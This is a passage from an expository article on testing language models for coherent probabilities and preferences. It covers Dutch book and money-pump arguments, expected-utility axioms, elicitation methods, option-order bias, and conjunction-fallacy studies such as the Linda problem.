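# Testing whether language models have coherent probabilities and preferences

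## What it means for probabilities and preferences to be coherent

Probabilities or preferences are coherent if they are consistent with one another. Someone who gives a 70% chance that a claim is true and a 60% chance that it is false has incoherent probabilities, because the two should add up to 100%. Someone who would take tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea has incoherent preferences, because the choices form a cycle. Neither depends on whether the claim is true or how good the drinks are. Philosophers, statisticians and economists worked out the rules of coherence in the twentieth century, mostly with people in mind. Since 2023, researchers have applied the same rules to large language models by asking a model for many probabilities or choices and checking whether the answers are consistent.

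### The rules of probability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three axioms of probability. Every probability lies between 0 and 1. A statement that cannot be false, such as "it will rain or it will not", has probability 1. If two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities, a rule called additivity.

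Some familiar rules follow from the axioms of probability. A statement A and its negation exclude each other, and one of them must hold, so P(A) + P(not A) = 1. A conjunction is never more likely than either of its parts. "A and B" and "A and not B" exclude each other and together cover every case where A holds, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), and the last term is at least 0. People often break this rule, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

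The usual argument for following these rules is based on betting. Suppose a subject treats its stated probabilities as prices, so that if it gives an event probability 0.7, it will buy or sell for 70 cents a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns probability 0.7 to a claim having support and 0.6 to the same claim lacking support. A bettor can sell that system both tickets for a total of 1.30 dollars. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the system loses 30 cents whether or not the claim has support. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, which are each fair by the subject's own stated probabilities but together guarantee it a loss. If the two probabilities summed to less than 1, the bettor would buy the tickets from the system instead of selling them.

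The same trick works when a subject gives a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts. Say the subject gives "A and B" probability 0.4 and A alone only 0.3. The bettor sells the subject a ticket on "A and B" for 40 cents and buys one on A for 30, which leaves the subject 10 cents down. If A and B both happen, the payouts cancel, and if A fails, neither ticket pays, so the loss stays at 10 cents. If A happens without B, the subject owes a further dollar and loses 1.10 dollars in total.

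*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states a theorem that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937. For a finite list of events, no Dutch book exists against a set of stated probabilities if and only if a single probability measure, an assignment that obeys the rules over all the ways things could turn out, gives every number in the set. So any violation, however many questions it involves, exposes the subject to a sure loss, and coherent numbers are safe from every finite set of bets at those prices. That safety matters because, as Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments*, if everyone were open to sure losses, the threat of one would be no reason to obey the rules.

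Philosophers disagree about how much Dutch book arguments prove about rational belief. Hájek notes that a person can decline to bet, or may need exactly one dollar for the bus and so value a second dollar differently from the first. These objections matter little when testing a language model, because nobody has to place the bets and the Dutch book is only used to detect contradictions.

One objection still applies. The rules require probability 1 for every logical truth, including those nobody has recognised. A mathematician who gives 0.5 to an unproved theorem that happens to be true is incoherent by this standard, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in such cases an intermediate probability may reflect the evidence better than certainty would. A coherence test can therefore end up measuring logical skill if the relations among its questions are hard to see. Li and colleagues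 avoid this by including in every question the definitions from which the required relations follow.

### Preferences and utility

The basic preference relation is "at least as good as", and two conditions make it orderly. Completeness means that, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, preferences over a finite set of options meet both conditions exactly when one can give each option a number so that preferred options always get higher numbers. These numbers, called an ordinal utility function, represent only the order of the options. For example, 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 300 describe the same ranking, so averages of the numbers and gaps between them have no meaning.

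Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but it excludes preferential gaps, where the agent neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. EJT illustrates the difference in *There are no coherence theorems* with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If a dollar is added to the egg, a person who was indifferent will now take the egg, because even the smallest improvement breaks a tie. A person with a preferential gap may still have no preference. Someone with a gap can still pick an option when required to, so a test that only forces choices between two options, without trying such small improvements, can't distinguish a gap from indifference.

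The standard argument that preferences should be transitive is the money pump, the counterpart of the Dutch book argument for probabilities. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of an academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean charges 20 dollars for each swap to a preferred contract. Starting with A, the academic swaps to C, then to B, then back to A, and is 60 dollars poorer.

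Someone who foresaw all three offers could stop partway, so Gustafsson also builds a version in which the charge comes first. The chooser can pay a small fee now to keep A, or go on to be offered B and, after refusing B, C. The chooser foresees that they would trade A for C at the last step, so refusing B would leave them with C. They prefer B to C, so they would accept B. But they prefer A minus the fee to B, so they pay the fee, even though they could have kept A for free by refusing both offers.

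A ranking shows that one outcome is better than another but not by how much. To measure this, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) used lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. In the encyclopedia's example, someone choosing a holiday ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 0.75. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are fixed.

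This way of measuring assumes that people value a lottery at the average of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived that assumption from completeness, transitivity and two further axioms:

- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, then some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If one lottery is better than another, it remains better after someone mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

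By their theorem, preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the preferred lottery always has the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The two new axioms make differences in utility meaningful, which allows us to predict the subject's choices between gambles it has not yet faced.

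Independence is the axiom people are best known for violating. In an example adapted from one the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the 1950s, one of 100 tickets is drawn. The first option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. The second pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66, and nothing on the last. Many people choose the sure $2,400. If the $2,400 on those 66 tickets is then removed from both options, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people switch to the $2,500. Under independence, making the same change to both options should not affect the choice, so no utility function can produce both choices through expected utility. Plenty of thoughtful people stand by both choices anyway, which is a reason not to treat every violation by a language model as a malfunction.

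Economists have a similar result for purchases, Afriat's theorem, which links the existence of a well-behaved utility function to the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). It is a separate question whether any of these theorems implies that capable AI systems will come to satisfy the axioms. EJT points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve exploitation.

### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

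Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. A forecaster in a place where it never rains could announce a 0.9 chance of rain and a 0.1 chance of a dry day every evening. These forecasts are coherent because they sum to 1, and a bettor who knew nothing about the weather could not build a Dutch book from them. But they are nearly as inaccurate as forecasts can be, and they are badly calibrated. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 0.9 chance of rain, it rains on about 90% of those days.

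A predictor can be calibrated without being coherent. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives a small example. An event A happens half the time. Asked about A, the predictor answers 1 whenever A is going to happen and 0 whenever it isn't, so its answers are perfectly calibrated. Asked about "not A", it always answers 0.5, which is also calibrated because "not A" happens half the time. Yet the two answers sum to 1.5 or 0.5 every time, instead of 1. A developer can truthfully call such a model calibrated even though it contradicts itself on every case a user asks about.

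Calibration does require answers to be coherent on average. Kato shows that if all the answers are calibrated, the average answer to each question equals the frequency of the event, and frequencies always obey the rules of probability. An identity that fails on average therefore shows that some of the answers are miscalibrated. Li and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on items to which exactly one of three labels applies. When asked about each label separately, Jev gave probabilities that summed to 1.14 on average. The true frequencies must sum to 1, so on average Jev overstated the probability of at least one label on those items, though the total alone doesn't show which.

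If anything, coherence is even less of a guarantee that preferences are good than that probabilities are. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still have terrible probabilities and goals.

### Language models as test subjects

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. To write an answer, the program usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary, and even a model that returns only a number may not return the same one twice. For this reason, Li and colleagues sent every question to Jev twice. They estimated how far a perfectly coherent system with the same random variation would appear to break the rules, and found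 that Jev's violations on negated questions were about five times that size.

Because of this randomness, a pair of probabilities that should sum to 1 but miss by 0.01, or a single preference cycle among three options that the model rates almost equally, may not be evidence of incoherence. A single answer doesn't establish a preference either, but a tester can measure how often the model picks x over y, for instance in 80 of 100 runs.

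Separate calls to a model ordinarily share no memory, so an earlier answer can't influence a later one unless someone includes the earlier exchange in the new request. This is convenient for testers, because when both questions are in one conversation, a model can adjust its second answer to match its first, as a person might after remembering having said 70%. If each question is sent separately, any agreement has to come from the model itself, and, as Kato remarks, nothing forces the answers to agree.

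The same model can also write as a cautious doctor or a reckless investor, depending on the instructions, and it isn't clear that the two characters should assign the same probabilities. Andrews suggests fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing coherence within it.

A model's stage of training also matters. Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may follow a question with more questions. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers, ratings and other rewards. Post-training can change both the model's answers and its confidence in them, so a finding about a base model may not hold for the assistant built on it.

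Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in language models, but substantially better compliance in models that used additional reasoning. A coherence score therefore applies to a model at a particular stage and with particular settings, which the product name alone does not identify.

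### Why researchers run the tests

One practical reason to test coherence is that the test needs only the model's own answers. Measures of accuracy and calibration also need correct answers to compare with, and *JevBench* (2026) notes that the available labels are often noisy. For a model in everyday use, labels may arrive weeks late or not at all. If a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, a tester can tell that at least one of the numbers is wrong without knowing anything about the claim. Passing the test doesn't show that the probabilities are right, since the rain forecaster above would also pass.

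The other motive concerns what kind of thing a language model is. When people talk about what a model believes or wants, they assume that its answers are consistent enough for one set of probabilities, or one ranking of outcomes, to describe them. The theorems make that assumption testable. If a set of answers meets all the conditions of the relevant theorem, some probability measure or utility function fits them, and, according to Andrews, no further test of the same data could reject the model on grounds of rationality. If the answers violate the conditions by more than chance variation can explain, no single set of beliefs or goals fits them exactly, and the tester has to measure how close the best fit comes.

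## Asking a model for a probability or a choice

Different ways of asking a model for a probability or a choice can give different answers. This section covers probabilities first, then choices.

### Written numbers and token probabilities

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number and use its written answer, called a verbalized probability. This works with any chat model, and the model can reason before it answers. But models tend to reuse a few round numbers. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose parameters anyone can download, 960 yes/no questions. It gave only eight distinct probabilities, and 70% of its answers were 0.95 or 0.05.

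Such coarse answers can make a model look more coherent than it is. A model that only answers 0.95 or 0.05 passes the negation check whenever it gives one number to a statement and the other to its negation, because the two sum to 1. It passes even if the numbers poorly reflect its uncertainty. It fails when it answers 0.95 to both, because the sum is then 1.90.

The other method is to ask for a one-word answer and read the probabilities the network gives to "yes" and "no" as the next token. These probabilities are much more fine-grained, and the tester doesn't have to sample any answers. But many commercial services don't provide token probabilities, and the model has no room to reason when they are read straight after the question.

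A token's probability is how likely the model is to write that token next, which may differ from the probability the model gives to the event. One reason is that the same answer can begin with different tokens. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to "yes", 0.25 to "Yes" and 0.35 to "no". Using only the lower-case tokens gives 0.30/0.65, or 46%, for yes. Counting both spellings gives 0.55/0.90, or 61%. Li and colleagues therefore added up the probabilities of the matching variants among the 100 most likely tokens before dividing.

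They also recorded the variants' total probability. The median was 0.97, but the total fell below 0.8 on 30% of the questions that asked whether "either" of two labels applied. When the total is low, the model would probably have started its answer some other way, and the ratio of yes to no describes only a small part of what it might write.

Another reason is label bias, a tendency to favour a particular word or letter whatever the question. If a model leans towards "no", it will give low probabilities to both a statement and its negation.

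### An audit of one model read in two ways

In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether Jev and Qwen3.8-27B obey the rules of probability on the same 160 items. For 100 items, the task was to classify the relation between two sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. For the other 60, it was to judge whether passages from a biomedical paper support a positive answer to a research question, a negative one, or neither.

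The researchers asked Qwen ten questions about each item. For each of the three labels, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. The last question asked which label applied. They read Qwen's answers from the first token and, when the question was whether a label applied or did not apply, also as written numbers. Qwen's reasoning mode was off.

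The probabilities of "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should sum to 1. The table shows how far the sums were from 1 on 480 pairs. The residual is the absolute difference between the sum and 1.

| System and readout | Average residual | Average of sum minus 1 | Pairs missing by over 0.1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 19.0% | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | −0.264 | 66.5% | 4 | 196 |
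| Qwen3.8-27B, written number | 0.122 | +0.054 | 11.9% | 47 | 10 |

The two Qwen rows come from the same network but show opposite errors. The first-token readout often rejects both a statement and its negation, while the written numbers more often accept both. A study that used only one readout would have attributed that readout's error to the model.

Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so coherent probabilities for "not X" must average 2/3. Qwen's average was 0.169 too low. It was 0.232 too low when the question listed the other two labels instead of using "not", so the word "not" doesn't explain the first-token result.

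Systems that answer near 0 or 1 have less room for error, so Li and colleagues also compared the 253 pairs where Jev and the first-token readout from Qwen gave similar probabilities to "the label is X". Jev's average residual fell to 0.028, while Qwen's was still 0.257. Greater confidence therefore doesn't explain the difference.

The probabilities also depended on the question's format. For the same label, the yes/no and "which label" questions gave probabilities that differed by an average of 0.091 for Jev and 0.131 for Qwen's first token. After each set of three yes/no answers was rescaled to sum to 1, the differences were 0.096 and 0.085. The "which label" format makes Jev's answers sum to 1, so that sum is not evidence of coherence.

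This small study tested only one language model, Qwen, with reasoning off. Li and colleagues cite other work in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly, so Qwen's numbers may not be typical of stronger models. They also used only one wording of each question, so some of the residual may come from sensitivity to wording. A tester can separate out that effect only by adding paraphrases.

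### Why related questions go in separate requests

Within one conversation, a model can match a new answer to an earlier one. If it gives a claim 0.7 and then gives the negation 0.3, that may only show that it can subtract. Testers therefore send related questions separately and repeat the background in each request. Li and colleagues checked whether this mattered for Jev by sending all ten questions about an item together, in shuffled order and under names that didn't reveal how the questions were related. The average residual on negation pairs was 0.064 whether the questions were sent together or separately. But Jev returns numbers instead of text, so this is weak evidence about a chatbot that writes one answer after another.

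### Forced choice and its alternatives

Many preference studies use forced choice, where the model must pick one of two options and can't say it is indifferent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Utility Engineering*, which reported that coherent utility functions emerge in larger models. They described two states of the world as options A and B, asked the model which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter.

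Forced choice gives a usable answer to nearly every question, in the form that statistical models of choice need. But the language model has to pick a letter even if it has no preference or would normally object to the comparison, so we can't tell from a single "A" whether it prefers that option.

Repeating the question gives some idea of how strong a preference is, but how often the model picks each option also depends on temperature. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) explain this using logits, the scores a network gives to possible tokens before converting them into probabilities. The odds of A over B depend on the difference between their logits divided by the temperature. If A's logit is higher by 1, the model picks A 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At temperature 0 it always picks A.

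A choice share of 73% means little unless we know the temperature. Temperature has less effect on rankings, because it never changes which logit is higher. When Mazeika and colleagues varied it for two models, the average utilities they fitted had correlations above 0.99.

Another approach is to add a third option, such as "no preference" or "I can't say". This lets the model report indifference directly, though it may also use the option to avoid sensitive comparisons where it does have a preference. A third option also doesn't remove the effects of order. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes a test of social bias in which the model could abstain. Moving the answers through all three positions made 7.8% of the questions flip between an answer and an abstention. The flips nearly cancelled out, so the abstention rate for a single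 arrangement was within 0.21 percentage points of the average over all three.

Models sometimes refuse to choose even when told to pick a letter. Dropping those questions leaves a sample that underrepresents whatever the model avoids. Token probabilities can also hide the refusal. Suppose "A" has probability 0.02 and "B" 0.01, with most of the rest on "I", as in "I can't choose between these". If the probabilities of "A" and "B" are rescaled to sum to 1, the model appears to have a 67% preference for A.

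Buchanan and Foster guard against this by measuring the total probability the model assigns to the offered letters, which they call a completeness index. Despite the name, a high score doesn't rule out preferential gaps.

### The order of the options

Forced-choice answers also depend on which option comes first. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose a hotel room for a user from each of 240 pairs, at temperature 0. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, always chose the first room. The researchers left it and three other small models out of their main results because their choices were too hard to interpret.

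They reported little or no systematic order bias in GPT-4o, but when they swapped the rooms and reran the test, they found a statistically significant lean towards option B. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini-3.1-Pro leaned towards A in both runs.

We can use the fitted coefficients to express these leans in money. For Llama 3.3 70B, being option A had about the same effect as a price cut of HK$660 to HK$960, on rooms that cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, being option A was equivalent to a cut of only HK$100 to HK$150. For GPT-4o, being option B in the second run was equivalent to a cut of about HK$130.

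Order matters less when the question has a clearer answer. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, measured how often a model's judgment stayed the same after they swapped the order of the two items. A model that answered at random would score 50%, and one that always picked the first item would score 0%. Ten models answering without written reasoning scored between 53% and 78% when judging which of two summaries was more coherent. One of them, Deepseek-chat-v2, scored 73% on the summaries but 92% when judging the order of events.

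A model's order bias isn't stable enough to measure once and subtract from later results. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which examines how models choose between texts, the share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 11% to 92% across 27 runs. Two runs of the same comparison with GPT-3.5 on the same day gave 11% and 49%.

A model may be biased towards an option's letter as well as its position. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, earlier research found that the letter usually matters more. A tester can separate the two effects by sometimes printing option B above option A. *GYROval* also says that telling a model the options are in random order, or asking it to reason step by step, doesn't remove the bias. For services that return only text, the remaining remedy is to rearrange the options.

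### Does "always A" mean indifference?

The standard remedy is to ask every question in both orders and average the results. Suppose a tester compares x and y ten times in each order, and the language model answers "A" every time. It then chooses x in all ten runs where x is option A and in none where x is option B, so the average is 50%. A fitted utility model can only produce 50% by giving x and y the same average utility, so it treats the language model as indifferent between them. If the tester had used only the first order, the data would have shown a unanimous preference for x.

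Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model that always picks the same letter should be interpreted as indifferent, because the format gives it no other way to express indifference. In their example, GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. With $10,000 it takes the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it takes the car in both. They also found that averaging over both orders helped the fitted utilities predict choices left out of the fitting. Buchanan and Foster's results support the same interpretation, since changes in presentation altered a model's choice only when it was close to indifferent.

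Critics of the study objected in 2025 that if the order of the options often decides the answer, the preferences must be weak, and the test may mostly measure answering habits. Defenders replied that the fitted model already allows for order as one of many sources of variation.

The better predictions don't show whether the model is indifferent or has a weak preference that the letter overrides. The fit should improve in either case, because averaging removes the effect of the letter, which a utility function over outcomes can't represent.

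A strong bias toward one answer letter can hide a preference, even when results are averaged over both orders of the options. Suppose a model's preference for x adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing x (the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of not choosing it), and the letter A adds 5 to the log-odds of whichever option has it. When x is option A, its log-odds are 6 and the model chooses it 99.8% of the time. When x is option B, its log-odds are −4 and the model chooses it 1.8% of the time. The average is 50.8%, though without the letter bias the model would choose x 73% of the time. With ten runs per order, the results would almost always look like indifference.

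A tester who can see token probabilities can average the log-odds from the two orders instead. This gives (6 − 4)/2 = 1 and recovers the 73%, provided the letter has the same effect in both orders. A tester who sees only text answers can raise the $3,000 in small steps. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent at $3,000, a slightly larger sum should make it take the money in both orders. The published example goes from $3,000 to $10,000, so we don't know whether it would.

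Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, give stronger evidence that averaging can hide choices. They gave 18 dilemmas to nine models, and each model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 with the options in each order. On one dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" every time, so on average it chose each option exactly 50% of the time. They compare this to an examiner who swaps the options on half the exam papers and concludes that a student who always marks the first option has balanced views.

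A dilemma is position-locked if the model's most common answer is the same letter in both orders of the options. With Opus, 61% of the dilemmas were locked through the subscription command-line client, 39% through the developer interface, and 22% with reasoning turned on. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share fell from 100% in a restricted client to 22% with reasoning on. Its score rose from 0.06 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 means an even split on every dilemma and 1 means the same choice every time.

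So a model that seems neutral through one client may make definite choices through another. The 50% may still be right, since a model could be indifferent when it has to answer at once and form a preference while reasoning. Won and colleagues don't claim that the answers with reasoning are the model's true values. Reasoning also doesn't reliably remove order effects. Liu and colleagues found that asking the 2024 models they tested to reason step by step didn't generally make judgments more consistent.

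Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of locked questions alongside the average. They estimate that a model with no preference and no letter bias would appear locked on about 34% of dilemmas by chance.

### What a study should report

Readers can only judge a coherence result if they know how the tester obtained the answers. A study should report:

- The exact wording of the questions, including any instructions that come before them, and the results for each paraphrase. Reusens and colleagues roughly halved the value that models placed on access to a hotel club by shortening its description.
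- The orders and labels of the options, with the results for each order as well as the average, and the share of questions on which the letter stayed the same.
- The number of repeats per question. If the true share is 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with 10 answers and 8 with 40.
- The temperature, and whether the probabilities are written numbers, token probabilities or counts of repeated answers.
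- Whether reasoning was on, and which client or interface the tester used.
- How many times the model refused or gave an unusable answer, on which questions, and how the analysis treated those cases.

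## Checking probabilities against the rules of probability

Testers can check a model's probabilities against an identity, an equation that every coherent set of probabilities satisfies, whatever the events are. They ask the model for each probability in a separate request, then put the answers into the equation with all the terms on one side. Coherent answers give zero, and any difference from zero is called the residual.

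Here are three identities for two events, A and B:

- P(A) + P(not A) − 1 = 0
- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0
- P(A) − P(A and B) − P(A and not B) = 0

A model that ignores the question and always answers 0.5 passes two of the three checks. It passes the negation check, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and the check that includes "A or B", because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. It fails the check that splits A into "A and B" and "A and not B", because 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5.

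The "A or B" identity adds two probabilities and subtracts two, so any constant answer cancels out. A model that always answered 0.9 would pass this check but fail the negation check, and a model that always answered 0.5 would pass both. A tester therefore needs several identities, including some with unequal numbers of added and subtracted probabilities.

The same thing happens with real systems. Jev's probabilities were much closer to coherent on negation pairs than on sums over three mutually exclusive labels, but Li and colleagues traced most of both errors to the same bias. Jev's probabilities for single labels were 0.047 too high on average, and this excess is counted once in a negation pair and three times in a sum over three labels.

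The bias nearly disappeared in another check. The probabilities of "the label is X" and "the label is either Y or Z" should sum to 1. Jev's sums averaged only 0.004 too high because its answers to the either-or questions averaged 0.043 too low, but individual sums were still off by 0.054 on average. Positive and negative residuals cancel in a signed average, so testers should also report the average absolute residual.

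Some rules are inequalities, such as the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than A. For this rule, the tester can only measure how far the probability of "A and B" exceeds that of A. A violation is clear evidence of incoherence, but a pass is weak evidence of coherence, because a model that always answers 0.5 never breaks the rule.

### The human-like pattern of 2024

In an early study, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events. Half the pairs were about the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "cold" and "rainy". The others were about political and social events, such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU. For each pair, they asked for the probabilities of the single events and of combinations using "and", "or" and "not", then checked the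 answers against eight probability identities.

Psychologists had already tested people with these identities. People's average residual is close to zero when an identity adds as many probabilities as it subtracts, positive when it adds one more than it subtracts, and about twice as large when it adds two more. All four language models showed the same pattern. A model that always answers 0.5 would have residuals of 0, 0.5 and 1 on these three kinds of identity. The larger model in each family had residuals closer to zero than the smaller one, but none of the models was fully coherent.

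The researchers also repeated each question five times at temperature 1. Answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, as people's answers do.

Zhu and Griffiths considered two explanations, both from research on people. Each assumes that a person has coherent probabilities underneath and estimates them by calling a few cases to mind and counting how many fit. In one, called probability theory plus noise, the person sometimes miscounts a case. In the other, the Bayesian Sampler, the person counts correctly but combines the count with a prior expectation, which pulls the estimate towards 0.5. If the underlying probability is θ, the person draws N cases and the prior has strength β, the average answer is

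(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, the average answer is 0.8θ + 0.1. If the underlying probabilities are 0.2 for "A and B", 0.4 for "A and not B", and therefore 0.6 for A, the average answers are 0.26, 0.42 and 0.58. The answers for the two parts sum to 0.68, which is 0.10 more than the answer for A, even though the underlying probabilities are coherent. Each answer includes an extra 0.1, so the residual grows with the number of added terms in excess of subtracted ones.

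Miscounting 10% of the cases also gives an average answer of 0.8θ + 0.1, so the two explanations predict the same average residuals. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that their data don't distinguish between them. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because, under certain assumptions, predicting the next word amounts to implicit Bayesian inference. One assumption is that the order of the observations doesn't matter, which they concede may not hold for the tokens of a text. They also didn't test a model trained in another way for comparison, so it remains a conjecture that next-word prediction causes the pattern.

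Later results only partly fit the idea that answers are pulled towards 0.5. Such a pull should make answers too high for statements true a third of the time and too low for statements true two thirds of the time. Jev's errors on single labels (+0.047) and either-or questions (−0.043) match this well, but its answers to "the label is not X" averaged slightly too high instead of too low. The first-token probabilities that Li and colleagues read from Qwen3.8-27B don't fit at all. They summed to 0.71 on average for three mutually exclusive labels, whereas a pull towards 0.5 would make the sum greater than 1.

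### The Linda problem

The best-known test of the conjunction rule is a puzzle that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. It describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first option can't be less probable than the second, but 85% of respondents chose the second.

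Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, planned to give this puzzle to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. In early trials, it consistently made the same mistake people make. Suri described the result in a widely read social media post, and the next day ChatGPT answered correctly. The researchers suspected that training on human feedback had changed the answer but couldn't confirm it.

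One study tested ChatGPT with a new problem instead of the Linda problem. It described a woman with long hair and a colourful coat reading in a café, and asked whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. ChatGPT broke the conjunction rule in 18 of 20 runs by choosing the artist who likes to read, as did 10 of 20 people. This was only one problem, but it shows why a correct answer about Linda is poor evidence that a model follows the rule.

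Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, examined this with hundreds of new problems and nine models. They wrote each problem in two versions with the same logic and counted the cases where a model got only one version right. If the change made no difference to the model, it should have gotten each version right in about half of those cases.

One experiment replaced the extra detail in the longer option with something unrelated to the story. In one example, Kai is a community leader who is passionate about his cultural heritage. The original options are that he is a law enforcement worker, or that he is a law enforcement worker who also joins cultural preservation organisations. In the changed version, the longer option has him learning to play the ukulele instead of joining these organisations. Across 400 problems, GPT-4o got 360 right only when the detail was irrelevant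 and 5 right only when it was relevant. A detail that fit the story made GPT-4o more likely to choose the longer option, much as it does with people. When the prompt included three solved examples, however, its answers differed between versions on only one problem, so it could apply the rule after seeing similar problems solved.

In another experiment, each prompt began with one solved example, either the Linda problem or a version about a man called Bob. Llama 3 70B solved 253 of 500 problems with the Linda example but not with the Bob example, and 18 with the Bob example but not with the Linda example. The corresponding counts for GPT-4 Turbo were 110 and 13. GPT-4o showed no such difference when it answered directly (14 and 18), but it showed one when told to reason step by step (64 and 22).

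Jiang and colleagues attribute these results to the name "Linda", which often appears in the literature beside the correct answer. But the Bob problem they print also has a different biography and job, and it lists the longer option first. The experiment therefore shows that the familiar example helped most models more than the new one, but not that the name was the reason.

A model can also get a question wrong because the question resembles a familiar puzzle. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a version of the Linda problem in which the story says that Linda is active in the feminist movement. The options are that she is a bank teller and that she is active in the feminist movement, so the second is correct because the story states it. The paper gives a solution by o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, as an example of context from the original puzzle corrupting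 an answer.

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev a classic conjunction problem and an edited version of it 500 times each. Jev was right every time on the original and wrong every time on the edited version, where it gave the correct option a probability of less than 3%. Across 30 further scenarios, it was wrong in 54% of 15,000 responses. Nine of these scenarios produced only wrong answers and eleven only right ones, so the 54% depends heavily on which scenarios the researchers wrote and is less precise than the number of responses suggests. In two scenarios, reversing the order of the options moved accuracy from 0% to 100%.

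General-purpose models do much better in *OptimismBench* (2026), which checked the conjunction rule on 50 items in English. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke it. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it on 5% of items and Mistral Large on 10%. But the benchmark also checked whether probabilities moved in one direction as a relevant quantity increased, and each of the five models had reversals on 28% to 33% of items.

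### A test with an unstated cause

The identities above combine events that the questions name. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a harder case, where the answer depends on something the model has to infer, such as whether a news source is careful. If this hidden factor Z has K possible states, the law of total probability gives

P(X) = P(z₁)P(X given z₁) + … + P(z_K)P(X given z_K).

LawZero, an AI safety organisation, trains its proposed predictor to be consistent in this way, and Potash wanted to know whether ordinary models already are.

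In one item, several news sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The model also sees how often claims like this one are true, the share of sources that are careful, and the sources' track records. From all of this, the correct probability that one of them, the Gazette, is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. Therefore

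P(closes) = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for these probabilities in five separate requests: one for the plant closing, two for the Gazette being careful or careless, and two for the plant closing if a completely reliable check established that the Gazette was one or the other. With K possibilities instead of two, this takes 1 + 2K requests. He then compared the model's direct answer for P(X) with the value implied by its other answers, which he calls the decomposition.

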